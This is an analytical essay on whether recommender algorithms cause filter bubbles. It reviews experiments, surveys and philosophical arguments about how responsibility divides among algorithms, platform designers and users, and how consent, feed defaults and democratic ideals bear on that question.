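In a 2024 version of the paper, Burton and colleagues describe the design. First, 497 Americans voted on 12 posts about each of six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were predictions that would turn out true or false, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Then 995 other people gave their opinion on each topic from 0 to 100, read three of the posts and gave their opinion again. Each person got posts chosen by one of five rules:

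- Random selection.
- Engagement, which chose the posts with the most votes, whether up or down.
- Personalised engagement, which chose the posts with the most upvotes from people on the reader's political side.
- *Bridging*, which chose the posts with the most even balance of upvotes from liberals and conservatives.
- "Intelligence-based" ranking, which chose posts that the other side liked and the reader's own side tended to pass over without voting.

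To compare two rules, the team repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each and checked which group did better. A group did better on matters of opinion if its members' views had moved closer together, and on predictions if their beliefs had become more accurate.

| Compared with | Bridging did better on agreement | Intelligence-based did better on individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 72% |
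| Engagement | 38% | 25% |
| Random | 35% | 80% |
| Bridging | | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | |

*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that personalised engagement, the rule most like a filter bubble, did worse on average than every other rule on agreement and accuracy. Yet its readers rated their posts as more insightful than readers under the other rules did, and gave them the most upvotes. Bridging brought people closer together than personalised engagement did, but random posts did so even more often. The results varied a lot by topic.

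This is direct evidence that one-sided posts can make opinions diverge, but the effects are probably smaller than they look. Burton and colleagues call some of them large because the groups differed clearly. Averages over 100 people vary about ten times less than individuals do, so a medium-sized difference between groups can come from a tiny change in each person. The team also drew all the groups for each rule from only about 200 people, so the groups overlapped heavily, and a figure of 65% doesn't show how likely the same result would be with new participants.

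The design may also explain why the results differ from those of Liu and colleagues. A personalised feed could consist entirely of posts from one side, whereas the slanted video site always offered one opposing video in four. Participants also gave their second answer immediately after reading, when the arguments were fresh, and nobody checked whether their opinions were still different a week later.

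### Why surveys of perceived bubbles don't settle the question

Surveys that ask people how one-sided their feeds are and compare the answers with their attitudes cost much less than experiments. In *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026) surveyed Romanian Facebook users before an election in 2025 and sorted them into three types. The largest consisted of younger people who knew a lot about how algorithms select posts but still showed strong confirmation bias.

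This pattern could arise because feeds strengthen people's views, because people with strong views build one-sided feeds, or because something else, such as an interest in politics, causes both. Opariuc-Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't allow causal conclusions. People's impressions of their feeds may also be wrong. Some questions were about users' own preferences, such as whether they prefer posts that don't make them uncomfortable, so the survey partly measured users rather than their feeds. Only 451 of the 6,625 people who opened the survey completed it, and they may well be unusual.

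In Levy's control group, people whose share of opposing news was one standard deviation higher were 0.38 standard deviations less polarized. Levy used the random offers to estimate the effect of changing that share and found a reduction of 0.13 standard deviations, about a third as large. Much of the correlation may therefore arise because less polarized people choose more opposing news. But the experiment measured about two months of exposure, while the correlation could reflect years of it, so some of the difference may be a long-term effect that the experiment missed.

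### What a null result can rule out

A null result is informative only if the study could have detected an effect large enough to matter. In the gun-control experiment by Liu and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on conservatives had an upper limit of 0.04 on the index from 0 to 1. Each question had five possible answers, so moving one level on every question changes a person's score by 0.25. The average would change by 0.04 if 16% of people moved one level to the right on every question and nobody else moved.

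The data therefore rule out a larger average effect with reasonable confidence, but one conservative in ten could still have moved one level, which would be a lot for 23 minutes of videos. Rare, large changes would also be hard to detect, because if one viewer in a thousand went from one end of the scale to the other, the average would change by only 0.001.

Multiplying such a limit by the hours people spend online won't give a limit for years of use, because the effect of each session might add to the last or fade before the next. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their results depended on how long people had been on Facebook. This makes it less likely that the experiment failed to change opinions only because long-standing users' opinions were already set, but it doesn't measure how those years had affected them.

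These experiments also change the feeds of very few people at a time. In the Facebook study, about one in 20,000 of the platform's monthly American users got the altered feed, so nearly all of the participants' friends kept their usual one. If people influence one another, changing everyone's feed could have a much larger effect. Suppose a new feed directly moves each person's opinion by 0.02, and each person also moves by 80% of the average change among their friends. If only one person gets the new feed, their opinion moves by about 0.02. If everyone gets it, the total change x satisfies

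x = 0.02 + 0.8x

so x = 0.1, five times as much. The 80% is invented, and with a weaker influence of 20% the total would be only 0.025. Nobody has measured the real figure for a whole platform.

Keijzer and Mäs add that the effect might not grow steadily. In some models, slight increases in contact among like-minded people do almost nothing until they reach a threshold, at which one more slight increase polarises the whole population. A small effect of personalisation could then matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how close a society already was to that threshold.

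Influence between users can also hide an effect within an experiment. Burton and colleagues point out that people in the control group may see posts that their contacts found through the altered feed, which makes the two groups more alike. Researchers could reduce both problems by changing the feeds of entire communities, such as all the students at some universities, and comparing them with similar communities whose feeds stay the same. Most of a person's friends would then have the same kind of feed, but the experiment would need many communities and, usually, the platform's cooperation.

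## Dividing the cause between algorithm, designers and users

Experiments can measure the effect of changing a feed, but people still disagree about what to blame when a feed is narrow. Some blame the learning process, others the companies that set its goals, and others the users. The argument for each view has a different weak point.

### The case against learning from past behaviour

Tang and colleagues call the loss of diversity inevitable, which is close to the strongest version of this argument. Miotto and colleagues expect filter bubbles to get much worse if nobody acts, partly because recommenders will get better at prediction. They don't attribute the problem to malice by platforms.

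1. *A system that learns from behaviour predicts what people will choose from what they and similar users chose before.* This is true by definition.
2. *It puts the items with the highest predictions first, so a feed resembles past choices more closely than the catalogue does.* But similar users' records can lead someone to things they would never have found alone. *Who Do We Blame for the Filter Bubble?* (2020), a chapter in a book edited by Kevin Werbach, describes research on more than 1,700 iTunes users in which recommendations helped people branch into new interests. A defender of the premise can answer that the same recommendations made users' listening overlap more, partly because the algorithms favoured popular items. Each person's range grew, but people became more alike.
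3. *People choose mostly from what they see, so the next training data contain more of what the system already favoured.* Engineers can correct for this, but only while an item still appears often enough to supply data.
4. *Nothing in the process brings back what has dropped out.* Exploration does bring it back, and it is arguably part of learning, because a system that never tests unfamiliar items predicts them badly. Defenders can reply that companies explore little because unfamiliar items cost clicks.
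5. *Therefore any system that learns from behaviour narrows what people see, whatever its designers want.*

The last reply undermines the argument, because if companies explore too little in pursuit of clicks, the narrowing comes from that goal and not from learning as such. There are also apparent counterexamples, such as the WeChat recommender that led people to read about slightly more new topics than their friends' sharing did. The argument therefore supports only a weaker claim, that learning from behaviour tends to narrow a feed unless someone works against it.

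### The case against goals and settings

In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, the legal scholar Natali Helberger (2019) concludes that algorithmic news recommendations are not inherently good or bad for democracy, and that the threats and opportunities come from how the media use the technology.

1. *Given the same users, different goals and settings produce different ranges of content.* The simulated shoppers who saw different products under different models support this. A critic can object that people may refuse what a broader system offers. In an experiment on a Chilean Twitter service, which the Werbach volume's chapter reviews, an algorithm built for diversity showed people more politically diverse accounts, but they accepted fewer of its suggestions than those of an algorithm that favoured similar accounts. Still, refusal doesn't cancel the whole effect. On the copy of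 YouTube, people with slanted recommendations did watch more one-sided videos.
2. *Someone chose those goals and settings and could have chosen others.* Companies may answer that competition forces their hand, since users will leave a varied feed for a more gripping one. The evidence for this is weak. Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero without losing engagement, and the experiments that moved hostile posts on X detected no change in time spent. Neither finding covers years of competition between platforms, however.
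3. *If an outcome depends on a choice that someone could have made differently, that choice caused it.* The trouble is that this applies equally to users' clicks. Defenders can point out that one decision by a company changes millions of feeds at once, which no user can do. That is a good reason to start with the company when looking for a remedy, but it doesn't make users' choices any less of a cause.

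The premises therefore support the claim that design is one cause of narrowing, but not the common conclusion that it is *the* cause.

### The case against users

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, defended the company along these lines in *You and the Algorithm* (2021), objecting to critics who portray people as "powerless victims" of manipulative systems. In a longer version that SmartCompany republished, he compares a feed to a dinner that one partner shops for and the other cooks. City A.M.'s *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed* quotes him as saying, "We need to look at ourselves in the mirror".

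Anyone who compares a recommender to a cook making dinner accepts that ranking contributes something, because a cook changes the ingredients. To clear the algorithm, a defender has to make the stronger claim that it only reflects what users bring, as a mirror would.

1. *People choose agreeable company and material before any ranking takes place.* On Facebook, the largest loss of opposing news came from whom people had as friends. Critics reply that Facebook suggested some of those friends. But simulated users with no history also separated into like-minded groups, on a platform with no learned ranking, so people's habits could be enough.
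2. *The recommender passes these preferences on without adding to them.* This premise is the weakest. Stray and colleagues criticise research that treats behaviour as if it revealed what people prefer, and the same mistake can enter a ranking. On X, posts that the algorithm promoted from followed accounts fitted users' values worse than those accounts' posts did in general. Defenders can cite YouTube, whose recommendations were more moderate than what partisans went on to watch. But a system that moderates people's choices isn't a mirror either.
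3. *Therefore people would see about the same range without it.*

Facebook's chronological feed contained more political and untrustworthy content than its ranked feed, which is evidence against that conclusion. So is the experiment on X, in which people who switched ranking on followed new accounts. The defensible version of the argument is Clegg's dinner analogy, which treats the feed as a joint product.

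### Bruns's rejection of the whole premise

The media scholar Axel Bruns thinks the search for a cause starts from a false assumption, because he sees little evidence that most people live in echo chambers or filter bubbles. He calls the idea that they do a "fallacy", and in *Some Reflections on the 'Age of Anger', for 360info* (2026) he dismisses blaming technology for public anger as "easy, lazy and entirely wrong". He argues that the extreme views some people hold are what matters, and that these people would express them elsewhere if they lost their present platform.

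Bruns's case in *Filter bubble* (2019) depends on a demanding definition. He says an echo chamber emerges when people choose to connect with one another to the exclusion of outsiders, and a filter bubble when they choose to communicate in that way. People must both seek out the like-minded and avoid everyone else, so a mild preference for similar people isn't enough.

By that standard, ordinary social media use looks fairly open. Bruns cites a 2016 Pew Research Center survey in which only 23% of Facebook users and 17% of Twitter users said that most people in their networks shared their political beliefs. People connect with relatives, colleagues and fellow hobbyists, whose political views then appear in the same feed. A 2017 analysis of German Facebook pages found that followers of most major parties, though not the far-right AfD, still met on pages about sport, entertainment and news.

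Committed partisans often pay close attention to their opponents. In *Simple Explanations in a Complex World*, Bruns describes a study of Twitter arguments about climate change in which each side mostly followed and retweeted its own members but often mentioned the other side. He adds that conspiracy theories linking COVID-19 to 5G phone masts could never have reached celebrities if the first believers had been cut off from everyone else. He thinks the problem is that people are too well connected and have more information than they can sort.

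This is a strong reply to the claim that most users hear only one side, but a weaker reply to more modest claims. If 95 of the 100 political posts in a feed come from one party, the feed fails Bruns's test because five posts got through, yet most critics would still call it narrow. The Pew survey asked about people's networks, but a ranking can hide posts by relatives who disagree. The conspiracy example shows that a group's messages reached outsiders, which doesn't establish that opposing messages reached the group. If ten members of a group of 1,000 post elsewhere, the theory can spread while the other 990 hear nothing against it.

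Bruns's evidence of contact also does not rule out echo chambers in Nguyen's sense, because their members can know what their opponents think and still distrust them. Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, criticise earlier studies for failing to separate hostile interactions from friendly ones. Without that distinction, insults across party lines would count as signs of openness.

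Bruns makes one exception to his rejection, for X, which he thinks Elon Musk has deliberately turned into a "pro-fascist 'filter bubble'" by hiding critics and promoting allies. That would be a clear case of narrowing by design. But hiding the same critics from everybody creates a shared bias rather than a personalised bubble. Bruns's 2019 definition also requires users to choose to exclude others, and hiding critics doesn't depend on that choice.

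### Why percentages of blame mislead

If the algorithm and users jointly cause narrowing, there may be no single answer to what percentage comes from each. The table shows why, using invented figures for the share of like-minded content in a feed, depending on whether the system personalises it and whether users are selective about what they click.

| | Users not selective | Users selective |
|---|---|---|
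| No personalisation | 50% | 60% |
| Personalisation | 50% | 85% |

Personalisation alone has no effect here, because users who click evenly show no preference for the system to act on. Selective clicking alone raises the share by 10 points, and the two together raise it by 35 points.

Removing personalisation lowers the 85% figure by 25 percentage points, and removing selectivity lowers it by 35. A critic could therefore say that personalisation causes 71% of the rise, and Facebook could say that users cause 100% of it. Both would be right about the effect of removing their chosen factor. The two reductions add up to 60 points, although the whole rise is only 35, because both include the 25 points that arise only when the two factors are combined.

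One way to make the shares add up is to introduce the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and average the effect of adding each factor across those orders.

| Order | Added by personalisation | Added by selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation first | 0 points | 35 points |
| Selectivity first | 25 points | 10 points |
| Average | 12.5 points | 22.5 points |

The averages add up to 35, but they don't predict the effect of any actual change. A regulator who banned personalisation would remove 25 points among selective users and none among the others, so neither group would see the average effect of 12.5.

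Epidemiologists face the same problem. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses figures on lung cancer among people exposed to tobacco smoke, asbestos, both or neither. The risk was 0.12% with neither, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. For a person exposed to both, removing smoking would have cut the risk by about 85% and removing asbestos would have cut it by about 79%, which adds up to 164%.

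Luo, Deng and colleagues attribute 51.77% of the responsibility to smoking, 45.57% to asbestos and the remaining 2.66% to background causes. Their formula is the same average over both orders. They assume that two active causes should share responsibility equally, which is a rule of fairness rather than a finding from the data. They also assume that neither exposure ever protects anyone from cancer. The equivalent assumption about feeds would be false if personalisation widens some people's range and narrows others', as it seems to do.

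The chapter *Who Do We Blame for the Filter Bubble?* divides the causes into mathematics, data and people. In its accompanying simulation, the same change to an algorithm has opposite effects in different settings. The users belong to two groups, whose tastes either overlap or lie at opposite extremes, and everyone starts out aware of only a few items. In each of 500 rounds, the recommender makes each user aware of an item, and the user picks something, usually close to their own taste.

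One version of the recommender always suggests the item most popular among the ten most similar users. The other picks at random from the items those users consumed, with popular items more likely to be picked. The simulation links two users whenever they consume the same item, and the table shows the share of links that connect users from different groups.

| Users' tastes | Always the most popular item | Random draw |
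|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 44% | 47% |
| Opposite extremes | 43% | 13% |

The random draw slightly increased what the groups had in common when their tastes overlapped, and almost eliminated it when they didn't. This is probably because both groups knew the most popular items, while the random draw included more of each group's niche favourites. No single percentage of blame for the random draw could be right in both settings.

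The chapter's three categories are also hard to keep apart. In the simulation, the chapter treats users' tastes as "data" and only their way of choosing as "people". When it discusses Facebook, it also counts the stories that friends share as data, although users chose those friends. Someone could therefore reduce the users' share of the blame just by classifying friendship as "data" instead of "people".

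The philosophers Baron, Beebee and colleagues argue in *How Much Did Each of the Authors Contribute?* that causation doesn't need to come in degrees, because people who ask for a degree want some other quantity, which they can use directly. For the invented feed, that means reporting what happens without personalisation, without selectivity and without either, because a single share would leave out that information.

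### Compared with what?

The size and direction of even a single effect depend on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose 70% of the political articles a recommender shows a reader agree with her views.

| Alternative | Like-minded share | Effect of the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Random articles | 50% | Narrows by 20 points |
| Her favourite newspaper | 80% | Widens by 10 points |
| Articles her friends share | 85% | Widens by 15 points |

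Real studies differ in the same way. The chapter in the Werbach volume cites Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), who compared ways of reaching news online. For hard news, algorithmic aggregators exposed people to more opposing views than going directly to their preferred sites did. Compared with randomly chosen news, the same aggregators might well have looked narrow.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A user thinking of quitting a platform needs to know what she would read instead, which is probably not a random sample of articles. A legislator who wants to require chronological feeds should compare the ranked feed with a chronological one. Assigning blame requires comparing the platform's system with what the company could reasonably have built, and people who agree on every measurement may still disagree about what was reasonable.

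This is part of what Stray and colleagues mean when they call the question of whether recommenders cause filter bubbles "not specific enough". The measures of a filter bubble they list include the gap between people's opinions and their contacts' opinions, the percentage of visits to news sites of the opposite slant, and the average slant of recommended videos. A recommender could easily score badly on one and well on the others.

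Some definitions of a filter bubble specify who is responsible before anyone has looked at the evidence. Leysen and colleagues' definition requires the loss of diversity to result from choices by the people with a stake in the recommendations. Bruns's requires participants to choose whom they talk to, so an algorithm that secretly removed every opposing post would not have created a filter bubble. A useful question would name the system, the users, the measure, the period and the alternative used for comparison.

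### Answering for an effect that needs users' help

Finding that a design contributed to narrowing doesn't settle whether its designers did anything wrong. They may say that they only made the narrowing possible and that users' own choices caused it.

Lipton, in *Causation Outside the Law*, discusses the attempt by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré to separate causes from "mere conditions". A fire needs oxygen as well as a dropped match, but investigators blame the match. A recommender's ranking is a poor match for the oxygen, because a company chooses the ranking's weights and can change them, whereas oxygen is there whatever anyone does. The comparison therefore gives designers little support for calling the ranking a mere condition and the user's click the cause.

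Hart and Honoré also held that a later person's free and informed act usually relieves the earlier person of responsibility. If I sell you a kitchen knife and you stab someone, the stabbing is your doing. But in a feedback loop, the system responds to the user's click with a new selection, the user clicks again, and the company can step in at any round, so the user's click doesn't come last.

A company can't reduce its own responsibility simply by showing that users were responsible too. If two people drop a sofa on a neighbour because both were looking at their phones, each was careless enough to deserve full blame. They might split the hospital bill, since their payments have to add up to the total, but blame doesn't have to be divided that way.

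Courts have sometimes imposed full liability for a small causal contribution. Luo, Deng and colleagues describe *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, a 2011 British case about a cancer that followed exposure to asbestos both at work and in the general environment. Exposure at work had raised the risk by only about 18%, but the Supreme Court held the employer fully liable because that exposure had "materially increased the risk". Whether to apply such a strict rule to news feeds is a question of policy.

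Foreseeability seems the better test for recommenders. The first engineers to weight replies heavily may not have expected this to promote insults. Once X's head of product had identified the reply predictor as the main source of ragebait, the company could no longer claim the effect was unforeseen. It then had to take reasonable steps to reduce the effect or justify leaving it alone, and the executive says the company did reduce it.

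The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, also asks why platforms that accept profit and influence from engagement with harmful posts should escape blame for those posts. This argument from consistency works best against a company that takes credit for connecting people but claims to be neutral when they fight. Profit alone doesn't prove fault, though. A pharmacy, for example, earns money from customers who misuse what they buy.

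### Whether clicks count as consent

*Epistemic Paternalism and Social Media*, a philosophical chapter, says people's bubbles arise through the "cooperation of internet filters and ourselves". Users who agreed to a narrower feed would have less to complain about, but cooperation isn't the same as consent, because people can cooperate in something they don't understand.

According to *As tech giants and algorithms distort the information landscape*, an essay on the duty to be informed, a person is fully responsible for an action only if they have some awareness of what they are doing, what will follow, what else they could do and why it matters morally. Someone who opens a video about a plane crash knows that they are watching a video. They may not know that more crash videos will fill tomorrow's feed, and they can't see which videos those will replace. Their click is probably consent to watch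 that video, but it is much weaker evidence of consent to the recommendations that follow.

Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* similarly objects that Clegg's essay assumes users are rational and make informed choices. Clegg partly concedes this, writing that people will be comfortable with such systems only if they can see more of how the systems work and have more control over them.

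Informing users may not change much, though. In a survey of Romanian Facebook users by Opariuc-Dan and colleagues, the largest group knew a lot about algorithms and still showed strong confirmation bias. In an experiment reviewed in the Werbach volume's chapter, an application showed Twitter users how partisan their networks were to encourage them to diversify, but the results were largely null. Some of these people may have understood their situation and been content with it, which would bring their clicks closer to real consent. Others may have wanted to change but not managed to.

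Consent also doesn't answer every worry about autonomy. Schuster and Lazar argue in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* that deciding what deserves attention is a moral skill, and that people who rely on recommenders may fail to develop or use it. A person could freely agree to such a system and still lose the skill. Newspaper editors have also directed readers' attention for centuries, so the objection must be to how much people now delegate or how little practice they get.

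### What defaults change

Platforms can obtain better consent by offering a real choice. In 2021, Facebook let users override its ranking and see the newest posts first, as City A.M. reported. But most people may never change such a setting. For example, if 10% of users switch away from the default feed, 90% will have the ranked feed when it is the default, but only 10% will when the chronological feed is the default. The company's choice of default then decides what most people see, even though users are free to switch.

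The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2019, would have allowed platforms to keep ranked feeds if they displayed a prominent icon and let users switch to a chronological feed. According to the chapter in the Werbach volume, the notice would probably not change behaviour much, given the null result on Twitter. Making the chronological feed the default would probably have a larger effect, but not necessarily a better one, because it would also bring back the untrustworthy posts that Facebook's ranking had reduced.

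Every platform must have a default, and no default is neutral, not even a chronological feed. Designers therefore remain responsible for the default even when they offer alternatives, but an easy and visible way to opt out shifts part of that responsibility to users who know about it and keep the default.

### When narrowing is only good service

Whether a narrow feed does harm depends partly on what the feed is for. A chess player who sees mostly chess videos, for example, has no obvious reason to complain. Helberger shows that people with different ideals of democracy will judge the same news feed differently.

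| Democratic ideal | What the recommender should favour | When a narrow feed is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Users' own interests and their control over the settings | When users chose it freely and can still learn what they need to vote |
| Participatory | A fair picture of the main views in society, and news that draws people into politics | When it helps a marginalised group find the confidence to speak |
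| Deliberative | Views the reader has not yet considered, in a calm and balanced tone | Rarely, on public questions |
| Critical | Minority and marginalised voices | When it gives room to people whom others ignore |

Narrow feeds are most acceptable under the liberal ideal. Citizens may watch cat videos all year if they want to, as long as someone alerts them to a crisis and they know enough at election time. A bubble can even be useful to democracy. In what Helberger calls "expertise bubbles", a specialist gets more and more material on one subject and can then advise everyone else better. Narrow feeds stop being acceptable when the recommendations don't match what people want or are meant to manipulate their political choices.

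These ideals lead to different rankings. Suppose 80% of a country holds one view on a tax and 20% holds another. A liberal recommender could reasonably give the majority view eight of ten places, because more people want to read it. A deliberative one would aim to give each view five, and a critical one might give the minority even more. Each would look biased by the standards of the others, which is why Helberger says there is no gold standard. The list also omits agonism, a family of theories that treats lasting conflict as a normal part of democracy instead of something for rational discussion to resolve. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) argues that work on news recommenders has mostly ignored it.

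Diversifying a feed also raises a problem of consent. A participatory recommender might detect that someone reads only sports and celebrity news and start adding politics. Helberger warns that the line between informing, educating and manipulating is thin here. Anyone who objects to engagement ranking because users never agreed to it should also object to secret diversification, even if it is well intended.

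Users don't have to hear every opposing argument. According to another Prindle Institute article, listening to people who disagree is an *imperfect duty*, like giving to charity. Nobody can fulfil it completely, so each person has some choice about when and how to do it. Staying on a platform where most people agree with you therefore doesn't automatically breach this duty, particularly if you read more widely elsewhere.

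But that latitude belongs to the user. The chess player may decide to skip the news tonight and catch up before the election. She doesn't get to make that decision if the ranking has already dropped election news from her feed because chess gets more clicks.
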